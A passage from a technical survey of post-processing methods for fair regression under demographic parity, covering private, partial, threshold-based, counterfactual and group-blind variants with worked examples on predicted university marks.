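where σ² is the variance of the noise and G the number of groups. The upper and lower bounds still differ in how they depend on the spread and the means of the features. The result assumes that n is large relative to d and to the smallest group's share, and that the method's unfairness shrinks like n^(−a) for some a up to 1/2. Nobody has worked out what happens for faster rates.

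The factor dG reflects the need to estimate d coefficients in each group. With the 35 attributes, two groups and 5,000 students of the Genoa data, dG/n is 0.014. The factor B is specific to fairness. It must be at least as large as every ‖β_s‖, and B² must be at least

(Σ_s p_s‖β_s‖)² × the average over groups of 1/‖β_s‖².

This product is 1 if all the coefficient vectors have the same length, and about 2.2 if two groups of equal size have vectors of lengths 1 and 3. The fair problem is therefore harder when the groups' predictions differ in spread, but not when only their average outcomes differ. In Chzhen and Schreuder's model, the groups share one set of coefficients and differ only in the intercept, and the minimax error is the same as for ordinary linear regression.

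### A version that protects privacy

The sorted lists contain the model's predictions for real people. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lists with noisy counts. The method is differentially private, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. If two datasets differ in a single record, no outcome of the algorithm may be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 1.1 for ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

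The algorithm divides the range of predictions into k bins and computes the share of the unlabelled sample in each combination of group and bin. Changing one of the N records moves at most 1/N from one share to another, so the shares change by at most 2/N in total. Adding Laplace noise with scale 2/(Nε) to every share therefore gives ε-differential privacy. The noise can make the cumulative shares decrease, so the algorithm then replaces them with a nearby non-decreasing sequence between 0 and 1.

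A linear program then finds the barycentre on the bins and an optimal transport plan from each group's distribution to it. To make a prediction, the method rounds the model's output to a bin and draws the new bin at random, with probabilities from the linear program. These later steps do not weaken the privacy guarantee, because they use only the noisy shares.

For predictions on a scale of length at most 1, Xian and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms and constants, the excess risk is at most

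√(kG/N) + kG/(Nε) + 1/k + E|η̂ − η|,

and the KS distance is at most

√(k/(p_s N)) + √k/(p_s N ε)

for the worst-off group, plus any disparity the user chooses to tolerate. The terms with ε are the cost of privacy. In the risk bound, this cost is smaller than the sampling error once N exceeds kG/ε². The best number of bins for accuracy is then about N^(1/3).

With 5,000 students, that rule gives 17 bins. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise summed over a group's 17 bins before the repair step, as a fraction of the group's size. The first row shows the sampling error at the middle of the distribution, which is present even without privacy.

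| | Group with 50% share | Group with 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Privacy noise, ε = 1 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Privacy noise, ε = 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.047 |
| Privacy noise, ε = 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.233 |

With two groups of equal size, privacy adds little error down to about ε = 0.5. For the small group, the privacy noise is as large as the sampling error at ε = 1, and at ε = 0.1 it is much larger than the signal in the data.

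The experiments fit this pattern. Xian and colleagues used the US crime data (1,994 communities, two groups) and a law school dataset of 21,983 students in four racial groups, the smallest with 628 training examples. The results hardly changed with ε until it reached 0.1 or the number of bins became very large. To isolate the effect of the correction, they applied it to the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so the experiments don't show how privacy interacts with an inaccurate base model.

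Using fewer bins always tightens the fairness bound because there is less noise to add up. On the law school data with ε = 0.1, 36 bins gave better trade-offs than 60 almost everywhere. A single bin is perfectly fair and had a mean squared error of 0.677 on a grade scale from 1 to 4. With one bin, the method predicts the midpoint of the scale, 2.5, for everyone. Predicting the average grade instead would give a lower error, unless the average is also 2.5.

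Strict privacy also makes it impossible to guarantee parity with certainty. A predictor that is exactly fair for one dataset may be unfair for another that differs in one record. A differentially private algorithm that can output this predictor for the first dataset must also be able to output it for the second. Xian and colleagues cite earlier proofs that only constant predictors avoid this problem, so their own fairness bound holds only with high probability.

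The privacy guarantee covers only the unlabelled sample. If the university trained η̂ on last year's marks without privacy protection, the model can still leak information about those students. Choosing the number of bins by trying several on real data also uses up some of the privacy budget, and Xian and colleagues' experiments, which compare many settings, don't account for this.

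## Removing part of the disparity, and other constraints

Exact parity can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the university's model predicts marks spread evenly from 20 to 30 for women and from 18 to 28 for men, with equal numbers of each. The gap is two marks at every rank, so parity adds at least 0.25 × 2² = 1 squared mark to the error. The random forest on the Genoa data had a total error of 1.31, which an extra squared mark would raise by about three quarters. The university might prefer to shrink the gap without closing it, or to close it only at the marks that affect decisions.

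### Shrinking the gap at every rank

Chzhen and Schreuder measure the disparity of a predictor f with the formula for the price of parity, applied to f's own predictions. For two groups it is

U(f) = p_1 p_2 ∫₀¹ (Q_1(u) − Q_2(u))² du,

where Q_s(u) is now the value of f at rank u in group s. For the regression function η, this number is both the disparity and the smallest increase in squared error that removes it. Their constraint, called α-relative improvement, is

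U(f) ≤ α U(η), with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α = 0 gives demographic parity, and α = 1 gives no constraint. The most accurate predictor under the constraint is a weighted average of η and the fully fair predictor f* from rank matching:

f_α(x, s) = √α · η(x, s) + (1 − √α) · f*(x, s).

Moving each student's prediction a fraction 1 − √α of the way from η to f* adds (1 − √α)² U(η) to the squared error, because the average squared movement is (1 − √α)² times what full parity requires. The gap at each rank shrinks to √α times its original size, so U, which averages squared gaps, shrinks to α times its original value.

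A triangle inequality shows that nothing does better. Take any f that meets the constraint, and let ν be the barycentre of its group distributions. Write dist for the square root of the weighted average squared transport distance between the groups' distributions. Then

√U(η) ≤ dist(η, ν) ≤ dist(η, f) + dist(f, ν) ≤ √E(η − f)² + √(α U(η)).

The first step holds because no common distribution is closer to η's groups than their own barycentre. The last step holds because changing η into f person by person takes at least as much movement as optimal transport, and because dist(f, ν)² = U(f). Rearranging gives E(η − f)² ≥ (1 − √α)² U(η).

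For the university's two-mark gap, the formula gives these figures:

| α | Gap left, in marks | Added squared error | Share of the full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.086 | 8.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.468 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.810 | 81% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 100% |

Halving the disparity U causes less than 9 per cent of the accuracy loss that exact parity causes, and Chzhen and Schreuder stress how small this loss is. It is small in large part because U squares the gap. At α = 0.5 the university still has 71 per cent of the gap. Removing a fraction r of the gap itself causes r² of the full loss, so the first tenth of the gap accounts for 1 per cent of the loss and the last tenth for 19 per cent. Stopping a little short of exact parity therefore avoids a good deal of the loss.

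These predictors are exactly the ones that no other predictor beats on both squared error and U. The university can see all the options by estimating only U(η), which requires a fitted model and unlabelled data. Adding a penalty c · U(f) to the squared error gives the same family, with √α = 1/(1 + c). A penalty weight of 1 halves the gap, and a weight of 9 leaves a tenth of it.

Because α is relative, it doesn't cap the gap in marks. At α = 0.1, a model that started with a ten-mark gap still has a gap of 3.2 marks, larger than the uncorrected gap in the university's model.

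Unlike the KS and TV distances, U depends on the scale of the predictions. Doubling all of a model's predictions doubles every gap between the groups and quadruples U, but KS and TV stay the same. U also avoids TV's oversensitivity to tiny shifts. In the earlier half-step example, U is 0.0006 for the shift of 0.05 marks and 1 for the shift of two marks. A limit on U implies only a weak limit on KS. For two groups of equal size whose predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 marks and means one mark apart, the bound Chzhen and Schreuder prove allows a KS distance of 1.8. The true value is 0.20, and no KS distance can exceed 1.

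They also let the user choose the group weights, which so far in this report have been the population shares. In the salary example, where the minority's prediction was 40 and the majority's 48, population shares gave both people 46. Equal weights give 44, and weights inversely proportional to group size give 42. Only the population shares keep the payroll constant, and the other two choices cut it by 8 and 16 for every four people at that rank.

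### What a finite sample adds

With limited data, the university pays for estimating η as well as for fairness. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any method that reliably satisfies the constraint has, with at least constant probability in the worst case, a squared distance from η of at least

max( δ_n, (1 − √α)² U(η) ).

Here δ_n is the best rate that unconstrained methods can achieve from n labelled examples. The fairness term doesn't shrink as n grows, because the bound measures distance from η, and a fair predictor has to stay some distance from η. The excess risk in earlier sections is measured relative to f*, so it can go to zero.

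The bound is tight, up to constants, in a linear model with normally distributed features that are independent of the group:

Y = ⟨β, X⟩ + b_S + noise.

The groups share the coefficients β and differ only in the intercept b_s, so U(η) is the weighted variance of the intercepts. With d features, G groups and noise variance σ², the best rate is the larger of an estimation term, σ²(d + G)/n, and a fairness term, (1 − √α)² U(η). With 35 features, two groups and a noise variance of 1, the estimation term is 0.007 for 5,000 students and 0.037 for 1,000, ignoring constants. The fairness term for the two-mark gap at α = 0.5 is 0.086, which is larger than both.

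The estimator that reaches this rate fits the model by least squares and then shrinks the intercepts towards their average. Shrinking by exactly √α is not enough, because the estimated intercepts contain errors. In simulations with five groups, ten features and 500 people, this naive version exceeded the permitted disparity in almost half of the runs. The corrected version multiplies √α by

1 − σ√δ / √Û,

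where Û is the variance of the estimated intercepts and δ is of order (d + G)/n, and it removes the whole gap if this factor is negative. In the simulation δ was 0.03, so the factor is about 0.97 when the true disparity is 25 and about 0.65 when it is 0.25. The corrected version met the limit consistently, but its error was consistently higher too. It also requires the noise level σ, or an upper bound on it.

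Outside the linear model, the university can average its base model and the rank-matched predictor with weights √α and 1 − √α. Chzhen and Schreuder tested this on 100 random splits of the US crime data. A random forest corrected this way gave a better trade-off at every α than either a corrected nearest-neighbour model or the linear estimator. The linear estimator could not reach very low disparity because it shifts each group's mean without changing the shape of its distribution.

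### Parity at chosen cut-offs

Under pay-transparency rules in the EU and the UK, employers report medians and quartiles, and audits of American lenders usually compare approval rates at the lender's own cut-off. Charpentier and colleagues therefore require parity only at a short list of cut-offs z_1, …, z_m. In their main version, the user also sets the shares, so that a fraction ℓ_j of every group must have a prediction at or below z_j. For example, requiring 50 per cent of each group's predictions to be at or below 24 sets every group's median to 24. In a second version, each group's share must match the share in the whole population. A third version requires the groups' distributions to match throughout an interval.

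The derivation is the one for the grid method with fewer constraints. Each person receives the grid value q that minimises

p_s(η(x, s) − q)² + Σ_j λ_{s,j} · 1{q ≤ z_j},

where 1{q ≤ z_j} is 1 if q is at or below the cut-off and 0 otherwise. Each group has one multiplier per cut-off, which acts as a toll on predictions at or below that mark, or as a subsidy if it is negative. If every grid value is a cut-off, the second version is the same as full parity on the grid.

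Suppose the university awards a scholarship for predicted marks above 25. Half of the women and 30 per cent of the men in its model qualify. To make 40 per cent of each group qualify, the university can lower women's predictions between 25 and 26 to exactly 25 and raise men's predictions between 24 and 25 to just above 25. On a fine grid, this adds the least squared error. Each adjustment affects a tenth of the group, and the average squared error rises by 0.033, a thirtieth of the increase under full parity.

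The correction makes predictions jump at the edge of each band. A man with η = 24.1 is moved to just above 25, while a man with η = 23.9 stays at 23.9. A prediction is moved across the cut-off when the toll exceeds p_s times its squared distance from the cut-off, so with the same multiplier the band is three times as wide for a group with a 10 per cent share as for one with 90 per cent. Predictions below 24 and above 26 don't change, so the gap of 20 percentage points returns if the university later moves the scholarship line to 27.

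For their main version, Charpentier and colleagues prove that the largest expected deviation from the required shares is at most

C ( 1/√N + L²/N ),

whatever the base model. The second term allows for people tied between grid values, and a closer count, like the earlier one for the grid method, makes it much smaller. The people at or below a cut-off are those below a single point of η̂, so at most one person per group can be tied there if no two have the same η̂. The mismatch in the unlabelled sample is then at most 1/N_s for any L, provided the search finds the exact minimum. The fineness of the grid doesn't affect parity at a few cut-offs.

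Their accuracy bound is the base model's average absolute error plus a multiple of the deviation above, and the multiple grows with the number of cut-offs. In their experiments with a decision tree on synthetic data, enforcing parity at the three quartiles greatly reduced the disparity there and reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distributions did. Adding more cut-offs lowered the KS distance and raised the error. The US crime data showed the same pattern. They warn that the choice of cut-offs is a value judgement, and that an organisation could use it to hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution.

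### Parity above a cut-off

A hospital that monitors its highest-risk patients may want parity among all high scores, without knowing exactly which cutoff it will use. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' cumulative distribution functions to agree at every point from a threshold z upwards. In their main version, the user also fixes the share v of each group that scores at or below z.

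Their solution uses ranks and has no grid. For a person at rank u of group s, the prediction is

- min( z, Q_s(u) ) if u ≤ v,
- max( z, Σ_{s'} p_{s'} Q_{s'}(u) ) if u > v.

The lower part of each group keeps its own predictions, capped at z, and the upper part receives the rank-matched average. If that average is below z just above rank v, some people in the upper part would be assigned exactly z and count as at or below it, so no exact optimum exists. Raising those people to slightly above z satisfies the constraint with almost the same loss.

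With z = 25 and v = 0.6, the top 40 per cent of women move down by one mark and the top 40 per cent of men move up by one. The women between 25 and 26 drop to 25, and everyone else keeps their prediction. This adds 0.417 to the squared error. The different constraints compare as follows on the same two groups:

| Constraint | Added squared error | Gap in shares at 25 | Largest gap at any cut-off |
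|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Parity at 25 only | 0.033 | 0 | 20 points |
| Relative improvement, α = 0.5 | 0.086 | 14 points | 14 points |
| Parity from 25 upwards | 0.417 | 0 | 20 points |
| Relative improvement, α = 0.1 | 0.468 | 6 points | 6 points |
| Full parity | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

For about the same loss of accuracy, the university can have either exact parity among the top marks with no change at the bottom, or a gap of six points across all marks.

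If the user doesn't fix v, Le Nhat and colleagues choose the value with the smallest error. In the example this is 0.64, and the error falls slightly, to 0.406. But with a high threshold, the smallest error can come from putting nobody above it. At z = 29.5, only 5 per cent of women and no men qualify. Raising men to that level adds far more error than lowering those women to 29.5, so the optimal v is 1. The two groups are then equal, but the hospital would have no high-risk patients to monitor. Fixing the share in advance prevents this.

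The algorithm is rank matching with the modified rule. It still splits the unlabelled data into two halves and adds noise to break ties. For a fixed v, the disparity exceeds the threshold by at most C/√(p_min N) in expectation, where p_min is the share of the smallest group. This holds for any base model and any data distribution. The accuracy bound needs conditions like those for rank matching.

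Le Nhat and colleagues tested the version with an optimised share on law school grades, crime rates and Californian house prices. They used random forests as base models and, for the house prices, took northern and southern California as the groups. As the threshold rose, the error fell from that of full parity to that of the uncorrected forest, and the KS distance rose. On synthetic data, one group's distribution had a gap just below the threshold and the other's piled up just above it. This method therefore produces a cliff at the threshold, as parity at chosen cut-offs does.

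### Equal opportunity for a numerical outcome

A perfect predictor can violate all of these constraints, as well as full parity. It does satisfy equal opportunity, which compares only people with a good outcome, but it isn't obvious how to apply equal opportunity to a number such as a mark, which has no built-in definition of a good outcome.

For yes/no outcomes, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, work with a score for the probability of a good outcome. They want the true positive rate, the share of people with a good outcome who pass the cut-off, to match between groups at every cut-off. Their measure of disparity is the average gap in this rate over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. They compute the scores

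(1 − r) · (original score) + r · (fully fair score),

and choose the r between 0 and 1 with the smallest measured disparity. The two ends are the same as in relative improvement, with r in place of 1 − √α.

Finding r is easy because the disparity is convex in r. The average gap over cut-offs equals the average absolute difference in score between people in different groups who have the same rank among those with good outcomes in their own group. Each score is linear in r, so this average is convex. The same argument works for false positive rates and for the sum of the two disparities, which gives equalised odds.

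A single number can't guarantee a disparity of zero, however. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that it came close on two standard datasets. They measure accuracy by absolute distance from the original score, so closing half of the gap loses half as much accuracy as closing all of it, compared with a quarter as much under squared error.

For a numerical outcome, one option is to define a good outcome as a mark of at least c and to require the same distribution of predictions among students who reach it. The grid method can handle this with a small change. Let π(x, s) be the probability that a student in group s with features x gets at least c. As in the formula for classification, the share of successful students in group s who receive q_ℓ doesn't involve Y:

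E[π(X, s) · 1{g = q_ℓ} | S = s] / E[π(X, s) | S = s].

Unlabelled data are therefore enough once the university has a model of π. Repeating the Lagrangian derivation gives the cost

−sλ_ℓ · π(x, s)/E[π(X, s) | S = s] + p_s(η(x, s) − q_ℓ)²,

and each student receives the grid value that minimises it.

The guarantee of parity for any base model does not hold here, because the constraint depends on π. With a poor model of π, the method equalises the wrong quantity, and more unlabelled data won't fix that. The method needs a model of π as well as one of η, since the average mark η doesn't determine the chance of reaching c. The full version of equalised odds would compare predictions at every possible mark. Even with marks grouped into ten bands, a grid of 17 values would require 170 multipliers, and some bands would contain few students from the smaller group.

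### Parity within ability levels

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, condition on ability instead of the recorded outcome. In their causal model, a student's ability V is independent of gender. Ability and gender both influence the features X, such as coursework, and X influences the later mark Y. Counterfactual fairness requires that a student's prediction would have the same distribution if their gender were different, their ability were unchanged, and random influences, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, were drawn again.

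They prove that, in this model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability. The most accurate fair predictor therefore matches ranks within each ability level, so a woman is ranked only among women of the same ability.

Because V is independent of gender, parity at every ability level implies parity overall, but the reverse doesn't hold. In a synthetic example, ability raises the feature X in one group and lowers it in the other. Overall rank matching pairs students with high X in one group with students with high X in the other, but students of equal ability have high X in one group and low X in the other. The root mean squared error was about 0.49 for overall rank matching, 0.58 for matching within ability levels and 0.64 for a predictor that used ability alone. Only overall rank matching left a disparity within ability levels.

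Ability is continuous, so almost no two students share a value. The algorithm therefore cuts the ability range into J intervals and matches ranks within each. Wide intervals mix students of different abilities, which causes an error of order 1/J, while narrow intervals contain only about N/J students, which causes an error of order √(J/N). The two errors balance when J is of order N^(1/3). Up to logarithmic factors, the remaining disparity and the extra risk relative to the ideal correction of the base model then both shrink like N^(−1/3).

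Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the ideal fair predictor with squared error shrinking faster than N^(−1/3). In the hard cases they construct, one group's predictions fall into two separate clusters, and the share in each cluster fluctuates slightly with ability. Any method has to estimate these fluctuations to determine whose predictions to move across the gap between the clusters.

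The upper bounds assume that the distribution of predictions changes smoothly with ability, and their constants are large. The disparity bound is

40M² · (κ G ln(2G))^(1/3) · (ln N / N)^(1/3),

where κ limits how fast the cumulative distribution functions change with ability. For M = 15, two groups, κ = 1 and N = 10,000, it gives about 1,230 squared marks, although predictions between −15 and 15 can't have a disparity above 225.

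This matters for their relaxed version, which mixes the base model and the fair predictor with weights √α and 1 − √α. It chooses α to meet an absolute budget for U, which fixes the problem with a relative limit, but the guarantee applies only to budgets at least as large as the bound. With these values, the bound doesn't drop below 225 until N reaches about 2.6 million.

The assumption that is harder to satisfy is that the university can work out V exactly from X and gender. Generali Lince and colleagues assume the map from features to ability is known and use existing methods to estimate it. They compared two of these methods on a law school dataset, predicting first-year grades for Black and White students. All figures are multiples of the uncorrected model's value.

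| Ability estimate | Method | Root mean squared error | Disparity within ability levels | Overall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Overall rank matching | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Matching within levels | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Variational autoencoder | Overall rank matching | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Variational autoencoder | Matching within levels | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

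With the causal model, matching within ability levels removed 99 per cent of the disparity at a given ability, with almost the same error as overall matching. With the variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables from the features, matching within levels left 77 per cent of the overall disparity. Parity within levels should imply parity overall if ability is independent of race, so this result suggests that the network's estimates of ability differed between the groups and that the correction therefore treated much of the racial gap as a gap in ability.

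The method's prediction for a student therefore depends on the assumption that ability has the same distribution in every group, which the data can't confirm. Under this assumption, any overall gap in predictions is due to bias or unequal circumstances, so anyone who disputes the assumption will also dispute the correction.

### Losses other than squared error

The university may care about something other than the average mark, such as the median, the tenth percentile for identifying students at risk, or the number of failed exams. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* covers absolute error, the pinball loss for quantiles, the Huber loss (which limits the influence of outliers), cross-entropy for yes/no outcomes, and Poisson and other generalised regression models.

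In every case, the fair prediction at rank u is the value q that minimises the expected loss

Σ_s p_s · C(Q_s(u), q),

where C(a, q) is the expected loss from predicting q for someone whose ideal unconstrained prediction is a. This requires that the outcome depend on the features and the group only through that ideal prediction. It also requires a negative mixed second derivative of C, which makes it cheapest to keep people in order, as squared error does.

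For some losses, the fair prediction has an explicit formula. For cross-entropy, the fair probability is the weighted mean of the groups' probabilities. For Poisson regression, the fair rate is the weighted mean of the groups' rates, so a model that outputs log rates has to exponentiate them before averaging.

For absolute error, q is the median of the combined outcomes of the people at that rank, which generally has no formula. Suppose men are 60 per cent of the students, the ideal predictions at some rank are 20 for men and 26 for women, and actual marks vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone at that rank then gets a prediction of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 26 = 22.4 under squared error and about 21.0 under absolute error. When the groups are far apart, absolute error puts most of the adjustment on the smaller group.

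This median depends on how marks scatter around the prediction, which the base model doesn't show. The same problem arises for the pinball and Huber losses. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* therefore fits the best ordinary model for each group, converts its outputs to ranks, and then chooses the single increasing function of rank that has the lowest loss. Every such function satisfies parity, so this second fit needs no fairness constraint. Unlike the plug-in correction for squared error, however, it needs recorded outcomes.

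## Prediction without access to the sensitive attribute

Nearly every correction so far uses the group of the person who receives the prediction, but that group may be unknown when the prediction is made. Students can decline to state their gender, or the university may remove it from applications before an outside agency scores them. The university then needs a group-blind predictor f(x). It can still use gender during training, with data from past students who stated it.

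The law can also forbid the use of group membership. In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act gave rise to two notions of discrimination, which Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) describe in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* Disparate treatment covers decisions based explicitly on a protected characteristic and intentional discrimination through proxies. Disparate impact covers neutral practices with an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Lipton and colleagues call the legal status of group-specific corrections debated, but since 1991 Title VII has explicitly barred employers from adjusting job test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 (the *Test-Achats* case) that insurers may not use sex to set premiums. The General Data Protection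 Regulation restricts the processing of data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

### A probability in place of the group

From here on, η(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the average mark of all students with features x, whatever their gender, and τ(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x) is the probability that such a student belongs to group 1. The grid reduction carries over, so parity is again one equation per grid value. By Bayes' rule,

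P(g(X) = q | S = 1) = E[τ(X) · 1{g(X) = q}] / p_1.

Parity holds when this share equals the share of all students who receive q, which means

E[(τ(X)/p_1 − 1) · 1{g(X) = q}] = 0 for every grid value q.

The average of τ must equal p_1 among the students who receive any given forecast. If half of all students are women, the students with a forecast of 24 must on average be as likely to be women as men.

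In the appendix to their 2020 paper, Chzhen and colleagues attach a multiplier to each equation and again minimise person by person. The best group-blind predictor on the grid is

g*_L(x) = ℓM/L, where ℓ minimises (η(x) − ℓM/L)² + λ*_ℓ (τ(x)/p_1 − 1),

and the multipliers λ* minimise

E[ max_ℓ { λ_ℓ (1 − τ(X)/p_1) − (η(X) − ℓM/L)² } ].

If the features carry no information about gender, then τ(x) = p_1 for everyone, so the multipliers have no effect and the raw predictions are already fair. If the features determine gender, then τ(x) is 0 or 1, and rescaling the multipliers turns the formula into the group-aware one.

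Comparing two grid values q_k < q_ℓ shows what happens in between. The higher value is cheaper when

η(x) > (q_k + q_ℓ)/2 + (λ_ℓ − λ_k)(τ(x)/p_1 − 1) / (2(q_ℓ − q_k)).

The group-aware method uses one cut point for women and another for men, while the group-blind method uses a cut point that varies linearly with τ(x).

To apply the formula, the university fits a regression model to estimate η and a gender classifier to estimate τ, then finds the multipliers from unlabelled students. It does not need these students' marks or recorded gender, because the expression for λ* contains only X. Chzhen and colleagues left the statistical analysis of this procedure to future research.

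### Why rank matching fails

Rank matching needs a student's rank within their own group, which the university can't look up without knowing the group. The university could guess the student's gender from the features and then match ranks as before, but Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that this generally fails to achieve parity.

Suppose women's predictions are two marks higher than men's at every rank, the groups are equal in size, and sex is guessed correctly for 80 per cent of each group, whatever the prediction. The full correction, using true sex, lowers women's predictions by one mark and raises men's by one. If it uses guessed sex instead, it raises the predictions of 20 per cent of the women and lowers those of 20 per cent of the men. Women's predictions then fall by only 0.6 marks on average and men's rise by 0.6, leaving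 a gap of 0.8 marks.

A better way of guessing would shrink the gap, but no group-blind method can equalise the groups while keeping all pairs of students within a group in strict order of η, as rank matching does. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) proves this under the assumptions that η itself violates parity and that no set of features determines a student's gender with certainty.

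Suppose a fair f kept strict order. Within each group, η would then be an increasing function of f. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, so this function would be the same for women and men. But f has the same distribution in both groups, so η would too, which contradicts the assumption that its distribution differs between them.

Giving everyone the same forecast avoids reversals because it creates only ties. If women's predictions are higher than men's at every cut-off, it is also the only way to avoid reversals.

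### Pairing students who look different

Divol and Gaucher also describe the most accurate fair group-blind predictor without a grid, for two groups. It depends on a student's features only through η(x) and

Δ(x) = τ(x)/p_1 − (1 − τ(x))/p_−1,

which is positive for students who are more likely than average to belong to group 1 and negative for those who are less likely. Students with Δ(x) = 0 keep their prediction η(x). The predictor pairs the others across the two sides and gives each pair a common forecast.

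For example, suppose half of the students are women, who form group 1. Ana has η = 24 and τ = 0.9, so Δ = 1.6. Four other students each have η = 22 and τ = 0.4, so Δ = −0.4. The five values of Δ sum to zero, so these students can share a forecast. On average they include 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5 women and 2.5 men. The forecast closest to their predictions is (24 + 4 × 22)/5 = 22.4. This lowers Ana's forecast by 1.6 marks and raises the others' by 0.4 each, so each student's change is proportional to |Δ|.

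In general, a pair with predictions h_1 and h_2 and weights d_1 and d_2 costs

(h_1 − h_2)² / (|d_1| + |d_2|)

per unit of weight, and the best pairing minimises the total. When the features reveal gender, |Δ| is the same for everyone in a group. The cost then depends only on the difference in predictions, and pairing students by rank is optimal. When |Δ| varies, the pairing has to take both η and Δ into account, and there is no explicit formula for it. The theorem also needs a condition like the absence of ties: the pairs (η, Δ) must not pile up on a curve that gives η as a function of Δ.

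Solving a yes/no problem at each threshold can sometimes avoid the pairing problem. The best fair group-blind classifier at threshold y accepts a student when η(x) ≥ y + κ(y)Δ(x), where κ(y) equalises the acceptance rates. The forecast is then the highest y at which the student is accepted. Divol and Gaucher prove that this gives the best fair predictor when no student rejected at a low threshold is accepted at a higher one. They also show how to construct cases where this condition fails, and in those cases, thresholding the best forecast at some y gives a suboptimal classifier. Group-aware prediction doesn't have this problem.

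The pairing can also be used to remove only part of the disparity. Generali Lince and colleagues add a disparity penalty with coefficient c to the squared error. If they measure disparity by squared transport distance, each pair's gap shrinks by the factor 1 + c(|d_1| + |d_2|). With c = 1 and the same pairing, Ana would get 22.93 and the other four 22.27. If they use total variation instead, a pair either receives a common forecast or keeps its original predictions. A common forecast for Ana's pair adds 2² / 2 = 2 to the squared error per unit of weight, so the pair gets one only if c is above 2.

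### Learning the multipliers from a stream

The algorithm that Chzhen and colleagues published in 2024 returns to the grid and supplies the search and the analysis that the 2020 appendix lacked. It allows any number of groups and random predictions. Write π(ℓ | x) for the probability that a student with features x receives q_ℓ. The constraint is

|P(prediction = q_ℓ | S = s) − P(prediction = q_ℓ)| ≤ ε_s for every group s and every ℓ.

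The user chooses a slack ε_s for each group. The slack applies to each grid value separately, so the deviations it allows can add up. With 61 values and ε_s = 0.004, a group's distribution can differ from the population's by a TV distance of about 0.12.

The small penalty that spreads the probability over several values is an entropy term, (1/β) Σ_ℓ π(ℓ | x) log π(ℓ | x). The sum lies between −log(2L+1) and 0, which is why the penalty adds at most log(2L+1)/β to the risk. The solution π(ℓ | x) is proportional to exp(β a_ℓ(x)), with

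a_ℓ(x) = Σ_s (λ_ℓs − ν_ℓs)(1 − τ_s(x)/p_s) − (η(x) − q_ℓ)²,

where τ_s(x) is the probability of group s given x. Each group has two multipliers per grid value, neither of them negative. λ_ℓs comes into play when group s receives q_ℓ too often, and ν_ℓs when it receives it too rarely. They minimise the smooth convex function

F(λ, ν) = E[ (1/β) log Σ_ℓ exp(β a_ℓ(X)) ] + Σ_ℓ,s ε_s (λ_ℓs + ν_ℓs).

The last sum makes every multiplier costly, so a multiplier stays at zero unless its constraint binds.

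One student is enough for one step of the search. The university computes η̂(x), τ̂(x) and the probabilities π(ℓ | x), and from these an estimate of each slope:

π(ℓ | x)(1 − τ̂_s(x)/p_s) + ε_s for λ_ℓs, and −π(ℓ | x)(1 − τ̂_s(x)/p_s) + ε_s for ν_ℓs.

The algorithm moves the multipliers slightly in the direction opposite to the estimated slopes, sets any negative multipliers to zero, and discards the student's record. Averaged over students, the estimated slopes equal the true slopes of F when η̂ and τ̂ are exact.

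As with the 2020 algorithm, near parity requires small slopes and not just a nearly minimal objective. But a multiplier that stops at zero can have a large positive slope at the minimum, so the slopes alone are the wrong measure. Chzhen and colleagues use the gradient mapping. Collect all the multipliers in a vector w, and let

G(w) = [ w − max(0, w − α∇F(w)) ] / α.

G(w) is the step actually taken from w after negative entries are set to zero, divided by the step size α. The squared amounts by which the constraints exceed their slack, summed over all groups and grid values, total at most ‖G(w)‖². The extra risk is at most ‖w‖ · ‖G(w)‖ + log(2L+1)/β.

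Ordinary stochastic gradient descent doesn't make G small enough. The gradient of F can change at a rate of up to 2βσ², where σ² = Σ_s (1 − p_s)/p_s, so a point where F is δ above its minimum can have a squared gradient norm of up to 4βσ²δ. For the error from the entropy term to shrink like 1/√T, β has to grow at least like √T. After T stochastic gradient steps, δ is of order 1/√T, so this bound doesn't shrink. The authors therefore use methods from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and from Dylan Foster and colleagues that aim directly for a small gradient. Allen-Zhu's method adds increasingly strong quadratic penalties to the objective, each of which keeps the search near its latest solution.

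### What the bounds promise

With β = T/(8 log₂ T) and L = √T, the total violation after T unlabelled students is at most of order

(σ/√T) · (1 + σ‖w*‖/√T),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where w* is the vector of optimal multipliers. The risk exceeds that of a benchmark by at most

(σ/√T) · ‖ŵ‖ · (1 + σ‖w*‖/√T) + M/√T,

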